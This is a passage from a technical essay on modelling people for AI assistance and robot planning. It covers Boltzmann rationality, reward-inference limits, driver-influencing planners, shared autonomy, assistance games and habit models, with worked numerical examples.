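In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) re-estimate β continuously and interpret it differently. Their robot is a small drone that has to avoid a person walking across a room. The drone's model assumes that the person takes the most direct path to a goal. If the person steps around a coffee spill that is missing from the drone's model, the model assigns that step a low probability, even though it is sensible. Fisac and colleagues therefore treat β as the drone's confidence in its model rather than as a measure of the person's rationality.

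At each step, Bayes' rule updates a belief over about ten values of β:

new belief in β ∝ P(observed step | β) × old belief in β

The method can also estimate β and the goal together by keeping a probability for every combination of the two. Between observations, it moves these probabilities slightly back towards uniform, so older steps gradually count for less.

Suppose the machine in the corridor example knows that the cook wants onions, and considers β = 1 and β = 0.1 equally likely. A step towards the onions has probability 0.88 if β = 1 and 0.55 if β = 0.1. After three such steps, the machine assigns probability 0.80 to β = 1 and 0.82 to the next step being towards the onions. If the cook then takes two steps away, these probabilities fall to 0.22 and 0.62. A machine with β fixed at 1 would still predict a step towards the onions with probability 0.88.

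For a walker in open space, a lower β spreads the predicted positions over a wider area, so the drone keeps clear of more of the room. Fisac and colleagues tested this by recording 48 walks by 16 people and flying a simulated drone through the recordings. They compared the adaptive method with fixed β values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three methods performed similarly. When people walked around the unmodelled spill, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, stayed further away than either fixed version, and reached its own goal sooner. When people headed for a goal missing from the drone's list, all three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

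The walkers in these tests were recordings, so they could not react to the drone. Real people might have moved aside or hesitated. Another limitation is that a low β makes all directions more equally likely, including some that no sensible person would take, without identifying where the person is going.

### What behaviour cannot settle

So far we have assumed that we know how people turn rewards into actions, apart from the value of β. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we can infer without that assumption. They define a *planner*, p, as the process that turns a reward function R into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits a person if p(R) equals the person's policy.

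"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns the person's actual policy, so it fits every reward function equally well.

To see what this means in practice, suppose our commuter drives the 11-minute route every day. Here are four explanations:

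- They value the river view on that route as much as two saved minutes, and choose perfectly.
- They care only about speed, but wrongly believe that the route takes nine minutes.
- They drive that way out of habit, and no preference comes into it.
- They dislike both speed and river views, and always choose the option they like least.

All four pairs predict that the commuter will take the 11-minute route tomorrow. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine knows the person's policy perfectly, so every pair that fits that policy makes the same correct predictions. If we only want to predict what the commuter will do under the same conditions, it doesn't matter which pair we choose.

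When conditions change, the explanations can imply different behaviour. If a road sign starts to show true journey times, the commuter with the false belief switches to the 10-minute route, while the one who likes the view stays. If roadworks add three minutes to the river route, both switch, but the commuter with the habit keeps taking it. A machine that has chosen the wrong explanation can predict a commuter's route perfectly until such a change and then predict it wrongly.

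The perverse commuter's reversed preferences and reversed planner cancel out, so this explanation matches the first in every setting, and no new road layout can distinguish them. The choice between them matters when the machine uses the inferred reward to help, because a navigation assistant that accepted the perverse explanation would recommend the slowest route with no view.

Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given a program for the person's policy, it takes very little extra code to add a planner that ignores rewards, or a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does, so these uninformative pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. Reversing both halves of a pair also adds very little code. A realistic pair has to describe the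 person's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes the realistic pair more complex than the uninformative ones.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that we have to add assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, because observation alone cannot supply them. People manage to judge each other's preferences, so they presumably share such assumptions. Boltzmann rationality is one candidate. It rules out by assumption a commuter who perversely acts against their own preferences, which seems reasonable, but it also rules out commuters who act from habit or a false belief, which are quite common.

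### Learning the planner

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data with weaker assumptions. They assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This does not exclude the perverse explanation, so they also assume either that the person's reward is known in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. Ghosal and colleagues' calibration tasks rely on the same kind of outside knowledge as the first option.

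Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. They trained it on simulated agents moving through 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. When some rewards were known, they trained the network on 7,000 grids with those rewards, froze it, and searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour on 1,000 other grids. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together.

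They tested 12 kinds of agent, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, with and without random noise. To score each method, they planned optimally for the inferred reward and measured the true reward that plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Learning the planner from known rewards scored 89.5% on average, and the version without known rewards scored about 85%. The same network scored 80% when trained to assume Boltzmann rationality and 67% when trained to assume optimality.

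But the network was a poor planner. When the agent was optimal, an exact planning algorithm scored 98%, while the learned planners scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the accuracy lost by using a learned planner outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their agents were all simulated, and a real person would not supply thousands of demonstrations.

The breakdown by agent supports Ghosal and colleagues' advice to guess low when estimating a person's rationality. Wrongly assuming that a Boltzmann-rational agent was optimal cut the score from 91% to 8.5%, while wrongly assuming that an optimal agent was Boltzmann-rational cut it only from 87% to 74%.

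Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted the agent's actions after they moved the walls but kept the rewards in place. For the optimal agent, the results were:

| Method | Score of the inferred reward | Actions predicted on new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98% | 26% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 87% | 62% |
| Network trained jointly, with no optimal starting point | 3% | 72% |

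The method with the least useful reward made the best predictions, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect. A planner and a reward can predict behaviour well together even if the reward is meaningless on its own. The exact planner's accuracy is low partly because several actions are often equally good and the agent takes only one. Still, a model can predict people well after a modest change of setting, of a kind its training covered, without having learned what they want, so predictive accuracy is weak evidence that an inferred reward is correct.

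### How much a slightly wrong model matters

We will never have a perfect model of how people decide, so we need to know whether a nearly correct model is enough to infer a nearly correct reward. Hong and colleagues prove two results on this question, one discouraging and one encouraging.

In tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, even a very small error in the model of how a person decides can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For any set of recordings and any error allowed in the model, however small, there is a true way of deciding that stays within that error but puts the squared error in the inferred reward weights above half its largest possible value. This holds even if every recorded action is the one the person was most likely to take.

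The proof changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the recordings. With continuous actions, a very narrow spike in probability at one steering angle barely changes the policy overall, but the inference depends entirely on the recorded angles. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because the person would have to favour one precise angle and almost never choose those right next to it.

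The encouraging result puts a limit on the error. If θ* is the true list of weights and θ̃ is the inferred one, then

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(true policy ‖ assumed policy)]

The left side is the expected squared error in the weights. On the right, KL is the relative entropy from the previous section, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving the model's error halves the limit.

This holds under two conditions. First, the true weights must be the only ones that best explain the data under the true model of the person. Second, the log-probability of each action, as a function of the weights, must curve downwards at a rate of at least c under both the true and the assumed model. Roughly, if raising a weight makes an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that break the second condition,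 although many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments.

For Boltzmann choices with linear rewards, c is the smallest variance of the feature totals over the permitted range of weights. The commuter's journey time has a variance of about 0.42 at a weight of −1 but only 0.05 at −3. If we permit weights as extreme as −3, the factor 2/c is about 37 and the limit is loose, because someone who nearly always takes the fastest route reveals very little about how much they value each minute.

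In simulations with gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues report the same result with demonstrations from real people.

This inequality is consistent with the earlier impossibility result, because its right side compares the two models at the *true* weights, which we do not know. For the perverse commuter, a model that assumes rationality fits the behaviour perfectly, but only with the wrong weights. At the true weights it would predict the behaviour very badly, so the inequality would allow a very large error. A close fit to the recordings therefore does not show that the bound on the error is small. Hong and colleagues also bound the error in the weights rather than the reward lost by acting on them, since a small error in the weights could always lead to a large loss in some new environment.

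### People who are still learning

All of these methods treat the person's way of choosing as fixed, but a person may still be learning what they like. A new cook, for example, may prefer tomato soup but not have tried it yet. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a predictor that sees a learner's actions but not the rewards the learner experiences.

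One result assumes only that the person is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that the average gap between their reward and that of the best policy shrinks to zero over time. A predictor can then provably do well at identifying the best action by guessing that it is whatever the person did last. If the person faces the same choice repeatedly and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the predictor's total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1.

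They also prove that no method can guarantee more than this. Someone who chooses the same dish every time might like it far more than the others or like all the dishes equally. The person has no regret in either case, so the error of a predictor that has to estimate every dish's value may never shrink.

Inferring a learner's rewards is easier if the learner makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that converge to the true rewards. The predictor can then count how often the person takes each action and invert the Boltzmann formula. If a commuter has taken three routes 67, 24 and 9 times, and β = 1, the inferred differences in reward are log(67/24) = 1.03 and log(24/9) = 0.98, close to the true differences of one minute each. Early mistakes matter less as the record grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total error of this method, both for a single repeated choice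 and for tasks with many states. The average error per step tends to zero if the person learns quickly enough. The predictor has to know β, the bound applies only once the person has tried every action, and it becomes loose if some actions are very rare.

Two further statements are conjectures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect that some method can also match a Boltzmann learner's eventual choice probabilities, with a total error that grows only as the square root of the number of steps. One conjecture covers a single repeated choice and the other covers tasks with many states. They prove that such a method would also identify the best action, but they have not found one, so they list that guarantee as open too. (Their proved limit seems to give a version of it already. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the action that looks best can be at most 2e worse than the one that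 is.)

A machine that has to cope with change may need to infer how a person ranks the alternatives as well as which action is best. If roadworks close the commuter's favourite route, the machine has to predict which of the other routes they would prefer, but their past trips provide no evidence about this if they never took the others.

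## Planning around the predicted person

Two machines with the same model of a person can behave differently, depending on how they plan with it. One might treat the person's next moves as fixed and avoid getting in their way, while another might choose its own moves partly for their effect on the person.

### Predicting, then keeping clear

The simplest planner forecasts the person's movements, holds the forecast fixed and finds a good path around it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes an example by Ziebart and colleagues, who modelled pedestrians as approximately minimising a cost. They used this model to calculate the probability that someone would occupy each location at each time step. Their planner added a penalty for entering locations that were likely to be occupied, and the robot took the path with the lowest total cost.

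This works well if the person hasn't noticed the machine or won't react to it, but badly in dense traffic, where a forecast may contain no gap large enough to merge into. Human drivers start to move over anyway, and someone usually makes room. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argue that staying out of everyone's way makes autonomous cars defensive and hard for others to understand. The car affects other drivers regardless, so they propose that its planner account for those effects.

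### Best response to a model of the person

When the machine and the person share a task, the usual method is to put the model of the person inside the environment. If π_H is the modelled policy and T the transition function, the machine can average over what the person might do:

T_R(s′ | s, a_R) = Σ π_H(a_H | s) × T(s′ | s, a_R, a_H)

where the sum runs over the human actions, and the reward is averaged in the same way. The person is now part of the dynamics, like a pot that takes 20 steps to cook, and only one decision-maker remains. In a small kitchen, a planner can work backwards from the last step to find the best response. In a larger one, the machine can play many simulated games with the model and improve by reinforcement learning. Either method works whether π_H came from a reward function or from imitating recordings.

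A machine that plays a best response can already influence the person to some extent, because the person's actions depend on the state, which the machine can change. If the model predicts that a cook usually picks up whatever is nearest, the machine can leave a dish beside the cook, who will then probably pick it up and serve the soup.

However, the policy is only best with the simulated person. Planning selects whatever scores highest with that simulation, so it tends to exploit any error in the model that raises the score. For example, if a cloned cook always steps aside in corridors because of an accident in the recordings, training would reward the machine for walking straight at people.

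### When the person's plan depends on the machine's

A policy π_H(a_H | s) reacts to what the machine has already done. Drivers also react to what they expect a car to do next. Sadigh and colleagues therefore make the driver's whole plan a function of the car's plan. If x₀ is the current state, and u_R and u_H are the action sequences of robot and human over a short horizon, the driver solves

u_H*(x₀, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

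and the car solves

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R))

R_H and R_R are the driver's and the car's total rewards over the horizon, and R_H comes from inverse reinforcement learning. The driver's optimisation problem is nested inside the car's, so the car predicts the driver's reaction to each plan it considers. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a leader–follower game.

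As a simplified example, suppose a car moves into a gap by an amount m and the driver behind slows down by an amount d. The driver dislikes slowing and dislikes being close to the car, while the car gains from moving over but also dislikes closeness:

R_H = −d² − (m − d)²

R_R = m − (m − d)²

Setting the derivative of R_H with respect to d to zero gives d = m/2, so the driver slows by half the amount that the car moves in. The table compares three ways for the car to plan.

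| How the car plans | m | d | Car's reward | Driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the driver will not slow | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.13 |
| Treats the driver's latest response as fixed, and replans until nothing changes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Nested optimisation | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The nested planner moves in furthest because it predicts that the driver will make room. This raises the car's reward from 0.75 to 1 but lowers the driver's from −0.5 to −2. The two equations allow this unless the designer includes the driver's interests in R_R.

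The nested planner also has the most to lose if the model is wrong. If the driver is looking at a phone and does not slow at all, moving in by 2 earns the car −2, while the cautious plan still earns 0.25. (In some tasks a wrong prediction leads to a good plan anyway.)

In real driving, u_R is a long list of steering and acceleration commands, and trying every plan is impossible. The planner instead improves a plan step by step along the gradient

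dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) × (∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The last factor describes how the driver's best plan shifts when the car's plan changes slightly. At the driver's optimum ∂R_H/∂u_H = 0, and this has to stay true as u_R changes. Differentiating it gives

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ × (∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R)

In the merging example this is −(−4)⁻¹ × 2 = 1/2, which matches the slope of d = m/2. The method requires smooth rewards and may stop at a plan that is only locally best.

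In simulations by Sadigh and colleagues, cars merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, and blocked two lanes to make them move to a third. At an intersection, one car backed up slightly to get the driver to go first. These manoeuvres came out of the optimisation; nobody had programmed them as signals. A user study in which people drove the other car suggested that the planner could bring about the intended changes. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) also report, in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, that a car planning this way was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle. Neither finding shows whether drivers would welcome being influenced this way.

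The driver in the nested model responds to the car's plan, which makes the model awkward to combine with reinforcement learning, where a policy picks one action at a time and produces no plan. When Swamy and colleagues trained a model-free learner alongside such a driver, they had to invent a plan for the driver to react to, which they computed by assuming the driver would keep a constant speed.

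### Helping before the goal is clear

In the driving example the machine knew the driver's reward function. A machine that helps someone often does not know what they are trying to do. Suppose the person wants either A or B. Helping with the right goal earns 4, helping with the wrong one earns −3, and a neutral action earns 1 either way. If the machine gives goal A probability p, helping with A has an expected reward of

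4p − 3(1 − p) = 7p − 3

which exceeds 1 only if p is above 4/7, or about 0.57. By symmetry, helping with B pays only if p is below 3/7. Between these values the neutral action is best. A machine that simply helped with the likeliest goal would do worse here: at p = 0.55, it would expect 0.85 instead of 1.

In the corridor example, the value of helping early depends on how reliable the cook is. If one step towards the onions raises the machine's belief that the cook wants them from 0.5 to 0.88, helping has an expected reward of about 3.2, so the machine should help after that step. If the cook is less reliable (β = 0.2), the same step raises the belief only to 0.60, and the expected reward of helping is 1.2, barely more than that of staying neutral.

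Javdani and colleagues applied this to *shared autonomy*, in which a person steers a robot arm, with a joystick for example, and the robot adjusts the motion to help. The standard approach, which they call predict-then-blend, picks the most likely goal and mixes the person's input with the robot's own plan for reaching it, giving the plan more weight as the robot's confidence grows. On a cluttered table, the robot may be unsure which object the person wants until late in the movement, so it gives little help before then.

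Their method considers every goal at once. If b(g) is the probability of goal g, and Q_g is the value of an action a when the goal is g, the robot picks the action with the best weighted average:

Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, a, u)

where x is the position of the arm and u is the person's input. (The original minimises costs, which is equivalent.) If two objects are both ahead of the hand, moving forward is good for both, so the robot can help even when it has no idea which one the person wants. If the hand is directly between them, no movement helps with both and the robot waits for a clearer sign.

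The robot updates its belief over goals using only the person's inputs, not the arm's movement. Otherwise it would move towards the object it thought most likely to be the goal, treat its own movement as evidence, and grow more confident without learning anything. The robot also calculates Q_g as if it will finish the task without further input from the person. This assumption is untrue, but it means that errors in the model of the person can affect only the belief over goals, not the values of Q_g.

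In a user study, people picked up objects faster and with less input under this framework than under predict-then-blend. However, their opinions were mixed and tended to favour predict-then-blend, the simpler method, because they felt more in control. This surprised Javdani and colleagues, since earlier work had found that people were generally more satisfied when they finished sooner. The robot had optimised for getting the object grasped, but users also cared whether they or the robot did the grasping. The framework allows a penalty for departing from the person's input, so a designer who knew how strong this preference was could include it.

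### Acting in order to learn the goal

Ideally, the robot would also consider how its actions affect the information it will have later. Planning this way means treating the task as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which part of the state (here the goal) is hidden and the planner must choose an action for every possible belief about it. Solving a POMDP exactly is usually impractical. The weighted average above is a shortcut called QMDP or *hindsight optimisation*, which assumes that the goal will be revealed after the robot's current action, whatever that action is.

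To see what this leaves out, suppose the machine has two rounds in which to help with A or B, starting from p = 0.5, and can also ask the person what they want. Asking earns nothing in that round but reveals the goal. Hindsight optimisation values each option as follows:

- Stay neutral: 1 now, plus 4 next round, for a total of 5.
- Ask: 0 now, plus 4 next round, for a total of 4.

It chooses to stay neutral. But if the person does nothing informative before the second round, the belief is still 0.5, the machine stays neutral again and the real total is 2. Asking would have yielded 4. Because the method assumes that the information will arrive whatever the machine does, it never gives up any reward to get it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) points out that the resulting estimate is a lower bound on the true cost.

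The omission may not matter if people reveal their goals anyway. If the person takes one step at β = 1 during the first round, the machine can expect about 3.2 in the second. Staying neutral then totals 4.2, slightly better than asking. At β = 0.2 the total is only 2.2, so asking is much better. Javdani and colleagues rely on the first case, since someone holding a joystick gives the robot constant input. They also suspect users would find repeated questions frustrating.

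Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, took the opposite approach and made learning part of the reward. Their car is unsure whether another driver is attentive or distracted, and at each step it receives

r_R = H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ × r_goal

H is the *entropy* of the belief, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the car is sure. The first two terms reward the car for becoming less uncertain, while r_goal covers its ordinary aims, including avoiding collisions. The researchers chose the weight λ by experiment.

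Suppose an attentive driver brakes with probability 0.9 when the car edges towards their lane, and a distracted one with probability 0.2. If the car initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to the driver being attentive and the driver brakes, that probability rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82. If the driver doesn't brake, it falls to 0.11. On average, the entropy of the car's belief falls from 1 bit to 0.6 bits. If the car stays in its lane, both kinds of driver keep going at the same speed, so the probability stays at 0.5.

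In simulation, the car edged into the next lane, braked lightly in front of the driver behind it or crept into an intersection, then watched how the other driver reacted. It identified the driver's state more accurately than a car that only updated its belief passively, which sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones. The researchers also ran a user study in which some drivers paid attention and others used their phones, and report that active estimation again did significantly better. They leave open how people would feel about being probed, and they don't claim to have found the best balance between learning about the driver and driving.

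Sadigh and colleagues' model of the distracted driver is rather odd because it puts less weight on avoiding collisions but is still given the car's plan in advance. It therefore represents someone who sees the car coming and cares less about a collision, whereas a driver looking at a phone has not seen the car. Both might fail to brake, so the car can still classify distracted drivers correctly. But sounding the horn would give new information only to the driver looking at the phone.

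### Assistance games

So far the person has pursued their goal without trying to inform the machine. People who want help usually do try, for example by pointing or by demonstrating a task slowly. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game that includes this, now often called an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same world, and both receive the same reward

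R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

The parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it. Each sees the other's actions. From the start, the robot's aim is to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. This avoids a flaw in copying an inferred reward function, which would lead a robot that sees someone making coffee every morning to try to get coffee for itself instead of bringing it to them.

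In their main example, the human and the robot each act once. The human values p paperclips and q staples at θp + (1 − θ)q. The human first makes two items in any combination, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Because the reward is linear in θ, the robot should act as if θ equalled its average under the robot's belief. It makes 50 of each if that average is between 4/9 and 5/9, 90 staples if it is lower, and 90 paperclips if it is higher.

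Suppose θ = 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects this kind of demonstration infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5. With a uniform prior, the average is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that θ = 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 at the start, the human raises the total from 46.9 to 51.

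A human who anticipates the robot's response should therefore make one of each whenever the resulting total of 51 is at least as high as the total from making two staples or two paperclips. Two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ) and two paperclips to 92θ, so this holds for θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the behaviour that would be optimal for a person acting alone is not always the best way to teach, and that designers should expect experienced users to depart from it.

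The Boltzmann-rational models in earlier sections also treat demonstrations as attempts to do the task well, so a machine using them will draw the wrong conclusions when a person is teaching. In simulations of a navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared efficient demonstrations with ones designed to inform the robot, across 500 random reward functions. The efficient demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there. In the example they illustrate, the informative demonstrator visited both good areas, and the robot learned much more about the reward. Informative demonstrations worked best when the robot assumed an intermediate value of the rationality coefficient, β. If β is near zero, the robot learns almost nothing from the demonstration, and if β is very large, many different reward functions lead to the same predicted path.

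Finding the best pair of policies for two decision-makers with private information is extremely hard in general. Assistance games are easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game reduces to a POMDP with a single decision-maker, and that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The reduced problem can still be very difficult, and a later method, AssistanceZero, is meant to solve larger ones.

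The reduction also assumes that both players have agreed on their policies in advance. Suppose the players in the example had agreed on the reverse code, where two staples mean "make paperclips". Neither would gain by abandoning it alone, because the robot's 90 items matter much more than the human's two. But if a human with θ = 0.9 uses the natural code and the robot expects the reverse one, they earn 10.8 instead of 82.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that we cannot program people to follow an agreed policy, and leave the coordination problem to later work.

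### How far each side models the other

The human in the assistance game chose an action by predicting how the robot would interpret it. The robot could then take that into account when interpreting the action, the human could adjust to the robot's new interpretation, and so on. In the paperclips and staples example, this process ends immediately because the robot's best response stays the same after the human switches to the informative demonstration, so neither has a reason to change again. In other tasks, the process may never end, or may have several possible end points.

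One way to stop the regress of each predicting the other is to assume the person knows the machine's plan. The modelled driver then has nothing to guess about the car, so the car can calculate the driver's response directly. But this driver always takes the car's plan as given and reacts to it. A real driver might hold their speed because they expect the car to back down, and the model cannot represent this.

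Another way is to cap the number of levels, as economists do in *level-k* models. A level-0 person acts without considering the other player. A level-1 person assumes the other player is at level 0 and responds accordingly, a level-2 person assumes the other is at level 1, and so on. In an example from *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024), a human and a machine must fetch a hydrant and a fire extinguisher, one each. The hydrant is nearer to the human. If the machine assumes a level-0 human who will take the nearest tool, it sets off on the long route to the extinguisher. If it assumes the human is watching, it can head for the hydrant and expect the human to see this and fetch the extinguisher.

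Yu and colleagues tested the idea with online workers. Two players moved around an 8 × 8 grid with four goals, two for each player, and scored if they reached goals of the same type without colliding. In the first experiment, 190 people played 30 games each after being told which goal to reach. A behaviour-cloned model predicted 79% of the actions of people it hadn't trained on, while the assumption that they took the shortest path predicted 45%. Another reward-based model might do better, because a grid often has several equally short paths and a Boltzmann model would allow for detours.

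The researchers used the clone as their level-0 person. Their level-1 person watches the machine and infers its goal by Bayes' rule, assuming the machine moves like the clone. This is inverse planning with an imitation-based model in place of the usual planner.

In the second experiment, 300 people saw between four and eight moves by each player and guessed which of two goals the player was heading for. When the machine took the shortest path or copied human behaviour, people were right only 55–60% of the time, little better than chance. Yu and colleagues then trained machines with a bonus for moves that let the level-1 model infer the goal. People guessed these machines' goals significantly better, and did best when the level-1 model used the clone instead of assuming optimal movement.

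For the final experiment, they trained several machine partners, each a best response to a different kind of player. The table gives the machines' average scores with simulated partners over 10,000 randomly generated grids.

| Simulated partner | Machine trained by self-play | Machine trained with level-0 clone | Machine trained with level-1 person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 0.625 | 0.525 | 0.618 |
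| Level-0 clone | 0.490 | 0.633 | 0.576 |
| Level-1 person | 0.641 | 0.657 | 0.768 |

Each machine outperformed the other two when paired with the kind of partner it had trained for. Assuming a level-1 person is therefore risky, since it gains 0.11 over the alternative if the partner is watching but loses 0.06 if they are not.

With 400 real people, the machine trained for level-1 partners scored highest. It scored significantly higher than the machine trained with the clone, which beat the one trained by self-play. Yu and colleagues also tested two machines trained with varied populations of artificial partners and no human data. The machine trained with the clone did not significantly outperform at least one of these, so in this task modelling human behaviour at level 0 added little beyond what varied training partners provided.

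They take the result as evidence that people act on their beliefs about the machine's goal. The second experiment casts some doubt on this, since people were poor at inferring goals from ordinary movement. Perhaps the winning machine had learned to make its goal obvious, which would help even people who made only crude inferences. The games were also short and played on a small grid, and the model assumes that people's inferences stay the same as they get used to the machine.

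### Proposals that take effort to check

An assistant that proposes edits also has to plan around the person's response. For the users in Zhu and colleagues' model, who may reject a good edit because checking it takes effort, the probability of accepting a proposal is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ × (gain − ρ × g(distance))))

The gain is how much the proposal improves the work in the user's view, the distance is how much the proposal changes the work, and g converts distance into difficulty of checking. The assistant does not know ρ, which sets how much that difficulty deters this user, and has to learn it from their responses.

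To take one of their examples, let κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, let the gain equal the distance, and let g be the distance squared. The user is equally likely to accept or reject a proposal at distance 2. We might expect this to be the most informative proposal, since its outcome is the least certain. But the information that a response carries about ρ is

κ² × g(distance)² × P(accept) × P(reject)

which peaks at a distance of about 3, where the user accepts only 18% of the time. A response there carries about three times as much information as one at distance 2, because ρ has more effect on the response to a larger change. At still greater distances the user almost always says no, so the response reveals little. Under fairly general conditions, Zhu and colleagues prove that the most informative proposal is always one the user will probably reject.

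An assistant that only tries to get its next proposal accepted will never deliberately use a proposal to test what the user wants. Zhu and colleagues' planner looks two proposals ahead. For each possible response, it works out what it would then believe about the user and what it would propose next. In one simulated task, the assistant had two proposals in which to find which of two goals the user preferred. The planner always used its first proposal as a test, which let it succeed in 81.5% of 200 runs. A planner that looked equally far ahead, but assumed that its beliefs would not change, never tested and succeeded in 55.5%. Hindsight optimisation assumes the opposite, that everything will be known at the next step, so it has no reason to test either.

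In a longer task with five proposals, where large changes took a lot of effort to check, their planner succeeded in 51.5% of runs. A planner that learned the same things about the user but looked only one proposal ahead succeeded in 21.5%. When checking took less effort, looking further ahead brought no improvement. The simulated users followed the response model that the planner assumed, so these figures show how much planning helps when the model is correct. The simulated users also judged each proposal on its own merits, whereas a real user might turn down an acceptable edit in the hope of getting a better one.

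## When people repeat the same mistake

After the commuter has taken the 11-minute route for four days, Boltzmann rationality still assigns that route a probability of only 0.24 on the fifth day, because the model treats mistakes as independent. That assumption suits slips of the hand, but people also repeat the same mistake. For example, a cook may always walk the long way round a counter. Researchers call this *systematic suboptimality*.

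A machine could explain the commuter's behaviour by updating its estimate of their reward to include enjoying the drive. But sometimes there is little doubt about the reward. Overcooked players know their goal is to serve soup, yet they keep making the same kinds of mistakes. To predict them, we need a model of someone who pursues a known reward but keeps falling short in the same way.

### A probability for each habit

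Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to whole policies instead of trajectories or single actions:

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Here J(π) is the total reward that the policy π earns on average. This is the *Boltzmann policy distribution*. The machine starts with this distribution over the policies the person might follow, then updates it and predicts the next action as it did with a list of possible goals.

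Suppose the commuter has one of three habits, one for each route. They follow the habit 90% of the time and take each of the other routes 5% of the time. As starting beliefs in the 10-, 11- and 12-minute habits we use 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 (before rounding, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090). On the first day, the predicted probability of the 11-minute route is

0.9 × 0.245 + 0.05 × 0.755 = 0.26

If the commuter takes it, the belief in the 11-minute habit rises to 0.9 × 0.245 / 0.258 = 0.85. The predicted probability that the commuter takes it again the next day is then 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.78.

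| Trips seen, all on the 11-minute route | Belief in the 11-minute habit | Predicted probability of the 11-minute route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 4 | above 0.99 | 0.90 |

We chose these starting beliefs by hand. The formula uses the total reward over the whole run, so a habit that wastes time every day becomes less plausible as the run gets longer. Over 20 days without discounting, the 11-minute habit takes 17 minutes more than the 10-minute one. At β = 1, the starting odds of the 11-minute habit to the 10-minute one are therefore e^(−17). Each sighting multiplies these odds by 0.9/0.05 = 18, so the machine would need six sightings to favour the right habit. A modeller who expects wasteful habits has to choose a lower β. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that their model may predict badly if people are far from optimal.

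The model also assumes that the habit never changes. If the commuter takes the 11-minute route for four days, then discovers the 10-minute one and switches for good, the machine needs another four days to favour the new habit. It would adapt faster if it gave older evidence less weight, as Fisac and colleagues' drone does. It could also model the commuter's choices as becoming less noisy over time, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning.

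### Where the consistency comes from

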